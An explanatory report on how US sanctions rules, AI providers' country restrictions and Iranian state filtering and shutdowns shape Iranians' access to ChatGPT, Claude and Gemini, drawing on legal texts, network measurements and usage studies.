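# Iranian access to foreign generative AI: sanctions, filtering and domestic alternatives

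## What US sanctions law and the providers' terms say

The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, generative AI services that produce text, code or images on request. A user in Tehran faces barriers both within Iran and on the providers' side.

The Iranian state filters the internet, blocking chosen sites and services inside the country. The Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which the Supreme Leader created by decree in 2012, sets internet policy, and the Communications Ministry oversees the networks that apply it. Users can get past the filtering with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country.

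The providers geo-block Iran, refusing requests from Iranian internet addresses. A VPN can get around this, but it does little against account checks. Zahra Jafarbeklou, reporting from Iran in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, writes that OpenAI does not accept Iranian telephone numbers for registration, so a user may load the page and still be unable to open an account. Payment depends on which cards the provider accepts, and sanctions have cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international transfers.

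No single decision would open these services, because the barriers overlap. Either state filtering or Anthropic's refusal to serve the country would be enough to make Claude unavailable in Iran, and *Is Claude blocked in Iran*, a page from the censorship-tracking site Voidly, lists both.

### The ban and its exemptions

By default, US law forbids anyone in the United States, and any US person anywhere, to supply goods, technology or services to Iran or its government, directly or indirectly. The ban also covers sales to a third country if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the product is meant specifically for Iran. It is set out in section 560.204 of the rules on Iran kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that writes and enforces sanctions rules. Those rules form part 560 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. This report uses the text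 in force in early August 2026, published as *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code.

An American company that answers a prompt typed in Iran is therefore supplying a service to Iran, whether its data center is in the United States or abroad. This is true even if the service is free, since OFAC would otherwise not have needed to license free services in 2010.

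Two standing exemptions in US sanctions law do little to cover chatbots. One is for personal communications that transfer nothing of value, which fits a private letter better than a commercial product. The other is for "information or informational materials," but it excludes material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. On a plain reading, a newspaper archive qualifies but a chatbot's answer does not, because the chatbot composes it after the user asks. The information exemption also does not cover exports of software that falls under US export controls.

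OFAC issues two kinds of license. A general license is a standing permission that anyone who meets its conditions may use without applying. OFAC grants a specific license to one applicant for stated transactions.

### From General License D-2 to section 560.540

OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), the final rule that gave the relevant general license its present form, describes how the license expanded. In March 2010, OFAC allowed free, publicly available services for exchanging personal communications over the internet. General License D added paid versions in May 2013, and D-1 widened the permission again in February 2014. OFAC issued D-2 on September 23, 2022.

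D-2 dropped the word "personal," so company video meetings and university seminars no longer had to qualify as personal communication. It also added newer types of services to its list of examples and expressly allowed the cloud services that support them. *OFAC Releases New Iran Internet Guidance* (2023), by the law firm HSF Kramer, quotes OFAC's explanation that the software and services people use to communicate online had changed since 2014. On May 17, 2024, OFAC moved the permission, with amendments, into section 560.540 of the regulations. D-2 no longer exists as a separate document, though debates still refer to it by name. OFAC has confirmed that everything D-2 permitted remains permitted.

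The core of the permission is one sentence. US persons may export to Iran services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet," and the examples that follow, the same in OFAC's *General License D-2* and in the current section, are these:

- instant messaging, chat and email, social networking, social media platforms and blogging
- sharing of photos and movies, web browsing, web maps and e-gaming
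- collaboration platforms, video conferencing and e-learning platforms
- automated translation and user authentication
- cloud-based services that support any of these, or any other transaction that the Iran rules authorize or exempt

Generative AI is not on the list. In September 2022 ChatGPT was two months from release, but OFAC did not add generative AI in 2024 either.

Exported software, such as a phone app, must meet a further condition that does not apply to hosted services. It must either be publicly available, as the export rules define the term, or belong to one of two lightly controlled classes. These are EAR99, for items without a specific entry on the Commerce Department's control list, and 5D992.c, for mass-market software with encryption.

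A provider still may not supply these services if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are intended for the Iranian government, unless they are publicly available and free. It may not supply them at all to other blocked persons, meaning people and bodies whose property US sanctions freeze. The authorization also excludes commercial-grade internet links, web hosting for commercial entities in Iran, and any activity that needs a license under part 744 of the export control rules, a provision that became important in 2026. US banks may process payments for permitted services but may not debit or credit an Iranian account, so a subscription can be lawful even when the subscriber has no simple lawful way to pay for it.

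Nothing in the section obliges a company to serve anyone. It removes a legal bar and leaves the decision with the provider.

### Is a chatbot "incident to" communication?

The case for a broad reading starts with the words "such as." OFAC describes the examples as "illustrative but not exhaustive," and has written that a qualifying service need not appear on any list. Some of the examples are also very different from conversation between two people. Someone who opens a web map is fetching information from a company's server, which is roughly what a chatbot user does. The list also includes automated translation, which is one of the things chatbots do best.

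OFAC's answers to frequently asked questions support the same reading. OFAC's *Compliance for Internet, Web Based Activities, and Personal Communications* treats paid productivity suites of the kind used to produce documents, spreadsheets, charts, music and images as software that enables communication. It also interprets the e-learning example to include tools students use to view course materials, complete tests and join discussions. Generative AI programs that draft text arguably qualify too if word processors do.

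The narrow reading rests on the word "exchange." Messaging, email and video calls connect people, while a chatbot's user interacts with a machine and may never share the result with anyone else. OFAC also does not accept all useful online software. It excludes enterprise management software, such as payroll programs, and requires every item in a software package to qualify separately. A general-purpose assistant resembles a package of tools for translation, tutoring, programming and data analysis. The package rule does not clearly apply to a single hosted service, but a cautious lawyer would worry about it.

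Until August 2026, General License G let US universities teach students in Iran online. It allowed ordinary undergraduate courses in the humanities, social sciences, law and business, but only introductory ones in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. OFAC evidently wanted to limit technical instruction. This is another reason for caution, because a chatbot will teach graduate-level engineering if the user keeps asking.

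The broad reading seems better for a consumer who uses a chatbot to translate, draft messages or study from existing course material. It is weaker for uses that have less to do with communication, and weakest when an Iranian company uses the API (the interface through which other programs call a model) to automate its business. On this view, the same product is licensed for some requests and unlicensed for others, and the provider cannot tell which until it receives the request.

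OFAC's guidance on cloud computing, a comparable case, limits how far providers must investigate the use of their services. If a French messaging company runs its app on an American cloud and offers it in Iran, the cloud provider must do due diligence with the information it has in the ordinary course of business, but OFAC does not generally expect it to evaluate the final use or user beyond that. The provider must do more due diligence if the French company sells payroll software instead. An AI company could argue by analogy from this guidance, though OFAC wrote it for hosting and did not mention AI models.

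OFAC's published internet guidance had no entry on AI or chatbots as of August 26, 2026, which leaves the question open. The office invites companies in doubt to call its compliance hotline or request interpretive guidance, and some AI company may have received a private answer.

### The tightening of 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, which runs export controls separately from OFAC, ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order novel because it treated a model itself as a controlled item and remote access as an export. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software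 was not an export. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone in response. By the end of June, Commerce had exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and a customer had challenged the order in court.

The order was aimed at cyberattack capabilities and was not specific to Iran, but it affects what section 560.540 permits. The section does not authorize activity that needs a license under part 744, and a provision of part 744 was one of the order's two legal bases. So while such an order applies to a model, OFAC's permission would not cover the model in Iran, even for translating a text message. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower interpretation, that Commerce wanted to contain particular offensive capabilities and was not claiming power over AI models in general.

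OFAC itself began tightening on August 24, 2026 with Operation Economic Outcast, a sanctions campaign against Iran, and indefinitely suspended five general licenses that day. They had covered some education by US colleges in third countries, personal remittances, conferences, sports exchanges and, under General License G, academic exchanges and online courses. On September 8 it suspended four more authorizations, all related to aviation or ship fuel and repairs. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not include section 560.540 in either list.

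The communications permission appears to stand, since later notices dealt with other matters. On October 1 OFAC added the automotive and rail sectors to its targets. The licenses it announced on October 15 were Russia-related (*Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation*, 2026), and on November 23 it added more Iranian people and firms to its sanctions list (*Iran-related Designations*, 2026).

The authorization for cloud services in section 560.540 has probably narrowed slightly. It allows cloud services in support of "any other transaction authorized" under the Iran rules. When OFAC suspends a license for online courses, cloud services that relied on that license are no longer authorized on that basis and must qualify as communication services themselves.

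Also on August 24, OFAC extended an older sanctions order to five sectors of Iran's economy: aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology (*Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902*, 2026). The Treasury gave Iran's attempts to acquire critical technology as one of its reasons. It can now sanction anyone it finds to operate in these sectors, but the determination doesn't freeze anyone's property until the Treasury names them.

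It is unclear what "technology" covers. According to the law firm Cleary's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026), OFAC has not defined what it means to operate in the new sectors, although in other contexts it has counted production, sales, financing and procurement. OFAC's updated guidance on the order, reproduced in *October 1, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions-law site Mr. Sanctions, defines construction, mining, manufacturing, textiles and finance, but not technology.

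This poses little direct risk to a student with a free account. An Iranian start-up that resells access to a foreign model, or builds a product on one, is more exposed because section 560.540 no longer covers services to it once the Treasury names it. Non-American providers also face a new risk. As Cleary explains, the United States can sanction foreign companies that materially assist a named firm, even if no American person, product or dollar is involved. Chinese and European AI companies could be sanctioned this way, though most of the ordinary ban does not apply to them.

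Section 560.540 provides for case-by-case decisions on specific licenses for communication tools outside the general permission and for projects that support internet freedom. On September 10, however, OFAC adopted a stricter policy, announced in *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026). It now presumes that it will refuse Iran-related applications, except where the law requires otherwise or in circumstances such as a risk to life or the environment. A provider that is unsure whether its chatbot qualifies for the general permission can still ask OFAC to interpret the rule, but if OFAC decides it doesn't, the provider is now unlikely to get a specific license.

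### Country lists and penalties

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Iraq, Afghanistan, Yemen and Sudan but not Iran. OpenAI may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses ChatGPT from an unlisted country or offers it to others there. The company keeps a similar list for its API and treats any place not on it as unsupported.

OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* explains that a person in an unlisted country gets an error message when trying to register or create an API key. Someone who registered in Germany may also have trouble logging in while visiting Tehran. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warned that paying with a method from an unsupported country would get the user blocked.

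Anthropic makes compliance with its supported-regions policy a condition of using Claude. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also bars organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organizations operate. The Dubai subsidiary of a Tehran software company would therefore be barred even if it never sent a request from Iran. When Anthropic announced the rule in September 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the company named Iran among the excluded countries, along with China, Russia and North Korea, and cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks."

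Anthropic has separate lists of supported countries for its API and the Claude website, and the Iranian reference site rgb.ir found Iran on neither. Google publishes a list of regions where it offers the Gemini API and AI Studio, its tool for developers, and rgb.ir reports that Iran is not on that list either. Google refers developers in unlisted regions to Google Cloud, but Jafarbeklou describes Google Cloud as geo-blocked in Iran too, and found in December 2025 that Gemini itself blocked Iranian connections.

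The providers' lists of supported countries are weak evidence of what sanctions require, because they don't include reasons for leaving a country out. OpenAI's list omits China, which is not under a US embargo like the one on Iran. Some of the company's reasons for omitting China could also apply to Iran.

### The dispute over over-compliance

Critics use the term "over-compliance" for refusing business that sanctions law permits, whether out of caution or to save money. Jafarbeklou argues that technology companies respond to a complicated rule with blanket blocks, which make the legal permission illusory. The essay draws on Alena Douhan, a United Nations special rapporteur, who found after visiting Iran that private firms, afraid of penalties, extend sanctions beyond their legal limits without being held accountable. It also partly blames Washington for keeping the rules so vague that withdrawing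 is the safest choice.

The charge holds only where the law permits the service, and Jafarbeklou assumes without argument that it permits chatbots. The essay treats the blocking of Gemini, Google Cloud, GitLab, Docker and Autodesk's engineering software as a single blockade. But Autodesk sells simulation and analysis tools, which section 560.540 seems unlikely to cover. A student who wants to translate an article with a free chatbot has a much stronger complaint.

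The companies have some reason for caution because the law is unclear. OFAC has not answered the central question in its public guidance, and in June 2026 another department abandoned its long-standing view of remote access without warning. A compliance lawyer who approved service to Iran on the broad reading would be relying on an analogy with web maps and word processors.

Enforcement risk is harder to assess. When OFAC announced the presumption of denial, it also announced that an individual would pay $1,427,230 to settle apparent violations that included management consulting for a leading Iranian software company. The office judged the conduct egregious and called Iran enforcement a top priority. The settlement gives some idea of how large penalties can be, but it provides little evidence of how OFAC would treat a provider that relied on section 560.540 in good faith, because advising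 an Iranian firm and collecting Iranian dividends differs greatly from offering a chatbot to students.

Telling civilians from the state is also costly. A provider with paying customers has to keep out the Iranian government and every blocked person, but an email address reveals little about who is behind it. OFAC asks for "reasonable, risk-based measures", not certainty, but checking IP addresses may not be enough. In 2004 guidance for online money-transfer firms, the office called IP address blocking effective but warned that it did not fully deal with the risk. Jafarbeklou accepts that screening would cost far more than the almost nonexistent revenue from Iran.

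This defense is much weaker for free services. If a free, public chatbot counts as a communication service at all, section 560.540 lets even Iranian civil servants use it. The provider would still have to keep out bodies that the United States blocks on other grounds, such as the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which it lists as a terrorist organization, but that is a smaller task than separating officials from ordinary citizens across a whole population.

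Jafarbeklou proposes that OFAC send the large technology companies "comfort letters" promising not to punish them for offering free scientific and development tools to Iranians. Such a letter would address the legal doubt and most of the fear of enforcement, but it is hard to imagine OFAC signing one in the climate since August 2026. Even if it did, Anthropic would still have the security reasons it gave in 2025, and no provider would have to add Iran to its list.

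## What tests of the network show

When ChatGPT fails to open in Tehran, OpenAI or the Iranian state may be blocking it, and the user often can't tell which from the screen. Engineers can usually narrow down the cause by finding the step at which the connection failed.

### Telling a foreign block from an Iranian one

To open a website, a device first asks the domain name system (DNS) for the numerical address behind a name such as chatgpt.com. It then connects to the server at that address and requests the page. A provider that geo-blocks Iran usually does so at the last step. Its server looks up the country of the sender's address and returns either a message such as "country not supported" or the error code 403, meaning "forbidden." A genuine refusal of this kind shows that the request left Iran.

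The Iranian filter acts while the request is still on its way. Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues (2025), in *IRBlock*, describe four methods:

- The filter intercepts the DNS query and sends back a false address: 10.10.34.34, 10.10.34.35 or 10.10.34.36. These are private addresses that work only inside Iran and lead to a block page.
- If the web request is unencrypted, the filter reads the site's name and returns a 403 page of its own.
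- If the request is encrypted, the site's name is usually still visible as the connection starts, and the filter forges a signal that ends the connection.
- The filter silently drops some traffic that uses UDP, a protocol on which many VPNs and newer web connections rely.

Both Iran's filter and foreign providers return 403 errors, so a tester can't tell from the error alone which one blocked the request. The filter cannot forge a page on a properly encrypted connection without triggering a browser warning, so a 403 received over one almost certainly comes from the provider or a company that delivers its pages. On an unencrypted connection, the tester has to check the page's code. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) found that the filter's 403 page during the June 2025 war with Israel contained a frame loaded from 10.10.34.34.

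Even specialists can mislabel a block. Payande's *Breaking the Web* examines Adobe, whose services depend on at least 531 domains. The Tehran E-Commerce Association found that sanctions-related restrictions at Amazon's cloud service blocked at least 60 of them, that Iranian restrictions blocked others, and that some faced both. Payande illustrates a restriction "due to sanctions" with a DNS query that returned 10.10.34.36. That is one of the three addresses Tai and colleagues trace to Iran's own filter, so the example shows an Iranian block. Adobe or Amazon might also have refused the request, but it never reached them. When a service is blocked on both sides, a test shows only the block that the request meets first.

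Finding where a block occurs also doesn't show who is responsible for it. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) points out that a website may turn visitors away because its own government ordered it to, for example through economic sanctions. A "country not supported" page proves that the provider refused the user, but not that US law required the refusal.

### The December 2025 tests from Tehran

Jafarbeklou repeatedly tried several services from ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Gemini displayed a message that the country was not supported. NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents, returned a 403 error, and Docker, a service for distributing packaged software, refused the connection. OpenAI's site loaded, but registration failed at the phone verification step.

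The Gemini result is the clearest evidence of a foreign block because the message gives the reason. The NotebookLM error is nearly as strong if the connection was encrypted, as Google's normally are. The Docker result is less certain because either the server or equipment along the route can refuse a connection. The filter that Tai and colleagues describe lets an encrypted connection open before cutting it, so an immediate refusal fits a foreign block better, but a screenshot isn't enough to confirm one. Neither OpenAI nor Iran was blocking the OpenAI page on the connections that Jafarbeklou used.

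These tests come from one person, Jafarbeklou, who published screenshots but no dataset and did not say how many connections the tests covered or which companies supplied them. Filtering differs between networks. When Tai and colleagues scanned Iran's roughly 11 million internet addresses from abroad between November 2024 and January 2025, more than 98 percent of those belonging to TCI, the largest network, triggered forged DNS answers, compared with fewer than 1 percent at the mobile operators MCCI and Irancell. Mobile customers may still have faced filtering, because a scan from outside can miss filtering that applies only to traffic from inside. Even so, the differences mean that a few home connections in Tehran can't represent the country. Jafarbeklou's tests are good evidence that Google refused Iranian users, but weak evidence of what the state was doing to AI services elsewhere in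 Iran.

### The 2024 study of AI censorship

*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (Berger and Shavitt, 2024), a much larger survey, found little to report about Iran. In March and April 2024, the researchers queried more than 850,000 DNS servers worldwide for the addresses of 61 AI-related domains, including those of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (now Gemini). They counted an answer as correct if the address belonged to the same network as the real site. In China, 97 percent of the answers for ChatGPT were wrong, and 14 of the 61 domains appeared to be blocked nationwide. In Russia, some internet companies blocked two domains.

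Berger and Shavitt found large-scale blocking only in those two countries. They mention Iran as a known censor but give no Iranian figures. If Iran had been forging DNS answers for ChatGPT nationwide, their method should have detected it, because a forged address such as 10.10.34.36 does not belong to OpenAI's network. The study is therefore some evidence against a nationwide DNS block on the main AI services in early 2024.

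The DNS survey isn't strong evidence, since the number of Iranian servers in the sample is unknown and DNS is only one of the filter's methods. In China, DNS queries for Bard returned correct answers, but OONI, a project that collects tests from volunteers, found that the connections themselves were blocked. The survey also couldn't detect geo-blocking, because a user in an unsupported country normally gets the right address and is refused only after connecting.

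### ChatGPT without a VPN, and then without access

On May 3, 2025, a user in Iran wrote on OpenAI's community forum that ChatGPT was working without a VPN, although the user's IP address was visibly Iranian and OpenAI still did not list Iran as a supported country. Another user in the thread, *Access to ChatGPT from Iran without VPN (May 2025)* (2025), guessed that OpenAI had lifted its restrictions. OpenAI did not reply in the thread.

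On October 20, 2026, the Iranian news agency Fars reported that a few hours earlier the ChatGPT app had begun showing users a message that their country was not supported. The exile news site Gooya carried the story from the Iranian outlet Rouydad24 as *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), or "Disruption of Iranians' access to ChatGPT." According to Fars, American AI services had been off limits to Iranian users from the start, but the Communications Ministry had been bypassing the ChatGPT restriction "at the infrastructure layer," so people could use the app freely. Those methods now seemed to have run into limits.

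Fars did not name a source for the ministry's role or explain how the bypass worked. If the account is right, an Iranian ministry was helping people reach a service that its American owner refused to provide. The error message suggests that OpenAI was the immediate barrier on October 20, but it doesn't show what had changed. OpenAI may have detected the bypass, or the ministry's arrangement may have failed or ended.

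The ministry's bypass is a plausible explanation for both the forum user's experience in May 2025 and Jafarbeklou's success in loading OpenAI's site in December 2025. But no known source links the Fars report to the forum post, and Fars did not say when the bypass began. OpenAI may instead have enforced its block unevenly, or relied on a database that placed some Iranian addresses in another country.

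Such a bypass could look like censorship in DNS data, depending on its design, though this is inference. The ministry could have had Iranian DNS servers answer a query for ChatGPT with the address of a relay, which would pass the traffic on through another country. "Anti-sanction" DNS services, which Jafarbeklou says Iranian students use, generally work this way. Berger and Shavitt's method would count the relay's address as a wrong answer, just like an address that leads to a block page. Alternatively, the ministry could have left the DNS answer unchanged and sent traffic for OpenAI's real address through a foreign network, in which case a DNS survey would show nothing unusual.

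When the Iranian filter intercepts a query, the address it returns matters. Tai and colleagues found that it intercepted queries for google.com but replied with an address that belonged to Google. They could not explain this and did not count it as censorship. To tell a relay from a block, a tester would have to connect to the address and see whether the service opened.

Fars also cited Behzad Akbari, a deputy communications minister, who said the United States had made about 30 percent of the internet's main sites and services unavailable to Iranians. Fars didn't list the sites or say how they were counted, so the figure can't be checked against network tests.

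### The January shutdown and the allowlist

For much of 2026, differences between AI services hardly mattered because the state cut nearly all foreign traffic. During both shutdowns, the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company discarded traffic at the main gateway it runs between Iran and the rest of the internet, while most of Iran's networks kept announcing their routes to the world. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that 80 to 88 percent of Iran's address blocks stayed visible. Monitoring only the route announcements would therefore have missed the shutdowns.

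The first shutdown began on January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combined data from several monitoring groups and found that traffic started to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. At first the authorities also disrupted the National Information Network, the domestic system that normally keeps Iranian sites running when foreign connections are down. By January 24, according to Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, the number of Iranian machines visible from abroad had dropped 98 percent, from about 935,000 to 19,000.

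The two studies date the end of the shutdown differently. Aceto and colleagues found that the full shutdown lasted about ten days, until traffic briefly returned on January 18. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the restoration to January 25, when machines began to reappear in large numbers.

Access returned under an allowlist, with the state permitting chosen services and blocking the rest. Aceto and colleagues, citing the digital rights group Filterwatch, report that the list included Google, Bing, Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the only chatbot named; Gemini and Claude do not appear. Traffic recovered to only about a quarter of its earlier level.

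The evidence for the allowlist is uneven. The London-based monitor NetBlocks described the new system but, as Aceto and colleagues note, did not publish supporting data. OONI's tests show that WhatsApp, generally accessible before the shutdown, was now completely blocked. The list of permitted services comes from Filterwatch's reporting, not from published tests of each service. Even if the state permitted ChatGPT, OpenAI's country rules still applied, unless the ministry was already working around them.

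### The wartime blackout

The second shutdown began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* cites traffic data showing a sudden drop at Iran's three main operators around 07:06 UTC and near-zero traffic by 11:47. NetBlocks put connectivity at about 4 percent of normal, and a day later another monitor, Whisper, estimated 1 percent. This time the domestic network kept running from the start.

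The blackout lasted about 88 days by the usual count, used in DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86, from March 1 to May 26, because their scans showed only a partial disruption on February 28. In late March and early April they could see only 10,000 to 11,000 machines, around 1 percent of the January baseline. They also tried to reach one address in every block that Iran announced, and about 97 percent did not respond.

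Under these conditions, tests of individual AI services are weak evidence of targeted blocking. Voidly's *Internet censorship detected in Iran* reproduces DNS results from the monitoring project Censored Planet for May 20, six days before the reopening. Every test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI model library Hugging Face gave an abnormal result, but there were only four or five tests per domain, all on a single network. Sites such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* failed in the same way, so the AI services were probably cut off as part of the general shutdown. Voidly lists the incident as suspected censorship and cautions that the measurements can't establish who caused it.

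Filterwatch reports that newsrooms, some government systems and holders of allowlisted SIM cards kept their foreign connections from the first hours of the war. It also obtained documents on a project at the mobile operator MCCI called the "Stable Communication Network," which gave selected customers unfiltered access through codes they dialed on their phones. MCCI deactivated the codes after they leaked, but Filterwatch's sources say it issued new ones.

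### Tiered internet and the reopening

These privileges are part of a wider policy of tiered internet, which gives chosen professions, institutions or paying customers better access than the public. In January, a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce required applicants to prove their identity in person, register fixed IP addresses and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection.

A commercial package, Internet Pro, followed in late February. Filterwatch found that it required a business license and identity checks, that only one operator offered it and that it was limited to the first 500 users. In practice, anyone with a license and enough money could qualify. By May the National Security Council had approved paid access for certain groups, with a daily limit on foreign traffic, according to DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026).

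Filterwatch says Internet Pro came with an international internet address as well as freedom from filtering. If an AI provider's database placed that address outside Iran, the customer would also get past the provider's geo-block. No published test confirms this, and the telephone and payment checks would remain. But the state may in effect have been selling a few businesses a way around both filtering and geo-blocking while most people had neither a foreign connection nor a reliable VPN.

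The public connection returned on May 26. In Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's tests, the share of address blocks that they could reach rose that day from about 2 percent to 10.5 percent. They tried only one address in each block, so the true shares could be much higher, but the abrupt change suggests a central decision. Over the next three weeks, false replies from equipment at the gateway raised the number of machines that scanners appeared to detect to 3.34 million, 3.6 times the January baseline. The equipment was replying on behalf of millions of addresses, including some that no machine can use.

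The reopening was partial for ordinary users. The Associated Press reported in *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) that service was slow and patchy, and that YouTube and Instagram were still heavily restricted, as they had been before January.

The state has also kept the means to cut the connection again. A ten-year strategy approved in February requires the Communications Ministry to be able to separate the domestic network from the outside world in a crisis. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports that Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, said in May that Chinese equipment was already in the country to throttle the internet permanently and leave monitored access for a select few. This is one official's account, and the public connection returned three days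 later.

In September the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, in *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* ("Iran's authorities criticize internet blocking"), wrote that Iran had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions. It did not say whether that meant the filtered internet of December 2025 or the much narrower allowlist of February. The ChatGPT refusals in October showed that neither would guarantee access to a chatbot. As of November 28, Voidly's *Is ChatGPT blocked in Iran?* could not show whether those refusals had continued, because the site had paused its live checks of ChatGPT while it reviewed their source.

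## How Iranians use foreign AI, and at what cost

Iranians use foreign AI services despite sanctions and filtering, but it is hard to tell how many do. A user behind a VPN may appear to be in Germany or Turkey, and people have reason to hide their location from a provider that could close their account. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect signs, including the wording of scientific papers.

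### Traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for ChatGPT's style in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate," which made the versions easier to distinguish. In tests, the classifier was right about 97 percent of the time on biomedical abstracts and 94 percent on a second collection, mostly computing, physics and mathematics. They then applied it to about 234,000 biomedical preprints and 106,000 others, posted between spring 2019 and March 2024.

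By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of preprints. The rate was 22.3 percent for China, which OpenAI does not serve, and 11.1 percent for countries with legal access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, papers whose authors all worked in restricted countries were more likely to show signs of ChatGPT, by 7.9 percentage points in biomedicine and 2.2 points in the other collection, adjusted for subject and month. In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major rival, neither collection showed a significant difference.

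Bao and colleagues conclude that country restrictions were ineffective in science. Their data show that the restrictions failed to keep scientists away from ChatGPT, but are weaker evidence that the restrictions made no difference. Scientists who write in English as a second language have more use for a writing aid, so they might have used ChatGPT even more with open access. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher in the restricted countries, but that group is mostly China.

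The study classes Iran as a restricted country throughout but gives no separate figures for it. More than 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, and the rest, mainly from Russia and Iran, are combined into a single group. In biomedicine, that group used ChatGPT less than China but more than countries with legal access. Iranian scientists may have followed the same pattern, or Russian papers may account for it.

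Scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. In *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a later study of Chinese university students, two participants, in philosophy and clinical medicine, had never used ChatGPT because they lacked a VPN or an overseas account. Two computer science students had gained access through internships in the AI industry and exchange studies in the United States. These are only four people in another country, but their experience suggests that a block that fails across a profession can still stop individuals who lack the right skills or contacts.

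### Surveys and usage data

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks Iran fifth among the countries where AI use is growing fastest. The share of working-age Iranians who used generative AI was an estimated 31.4 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. This growth is relative, so a rise from 10 to 13.1 percent would give about the same figure. Microsoft estimates use across whole populations from data its products send back, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

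The increase is surprising because the state cut or restricted foreign connections for much of that quarter. Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft counts anyone who used an AI product during the period, so someone who tried a chatbot in the first week of January could be counted. The report also doesn't discuss how VPNs affect its country estimates. The figure is reasonable evidence that use was growing in Iran, but it is little help in judging how often people could connect.

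Recent Iranian surveys cover internet use in general. In October 2025 Meysam Gholami, acting head of the state-run Research Institute of Cyberspace, presented a poll in which about 61 percent of users reported using free VPNs and similar tools. According to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, 10 percent kept a VPN on almost always, 53 percent turned one on for specific tasks and 14 percent used none. The last three figures account for only 77 percent of respondents.

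A 2026 survey by the Iranian Students Polling Agency found that Iranian users spent an average of 4 hours and 3 minutes a day online. Filterwatch's *Network monitoring July 2026* (2026) puts this about 39 percent below the global average and reports that the share of heavy users had fallen sharply since June 2025. People could still be using chatbots more while spending less time online.

Cohoon (2025), in *Digital Iran Reloaded*, collected 660 usable survey responses from Iranian gamers and interviewed 22 of them, all in Tehran, about VPNs and censorship. Gamers are useful for studying workarounds, but they are more technically skilled than the public. None of these surveys is a sound basis for estimating how many Iranians use ChatGPT or any other chatbot.

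### VPNs, borrowed accounts and resellers

A VPN can get past filtering and geo-blocking but not the telephone and payment checks, and it helps little during a shutdown. If the VPN fails for a moment, the AI provider may see the user's real IP address and suspend the account.

Free VPNs also carry security risks. Gholami warned that they could expose users' private data, and criminals or spies can exploit the demand for them to lure victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian hacker who used Claude to build web pages that appeared to offer censorship-circumvention tools but were meant to deliver malicious content only to visitors with Iranian addresses.

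The legal risk of using a VPN is harder to judge. Cohoon cites a 2024 Filterwatch article whose title describes VPN use as prohibited but not criminalized. The article predates the 2026 war, so it is a poor guide to how the authorities would treat users now.

Anti-sanction DNS services can get past a provider's geo-block but usually not the Iranian filter, so they help mainly with sites that the state allows. They don't bypass the phone and payment checks. The DNS operator can see which services a person uses and could redirect them to a fake page, though the browser should normally warn them.

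A foreign phone number lets a user register but doesn't get around filtering or the address check. If the number was bought or borrowed, whoever controls it later may be able to take over the account. Bao and colleagues describe a market in numbers, ready-made accounts and relay servers that emerged quickly, after ChatGPT's release, in countries where OpenAI did not offer it.

People who share an account split the cost of the subscription, and most of them don't have to register. But everyone with the password can usually read everyone else's conversations, and if one person carelessly logs in from an Iranian address, the whole group can lose the account.

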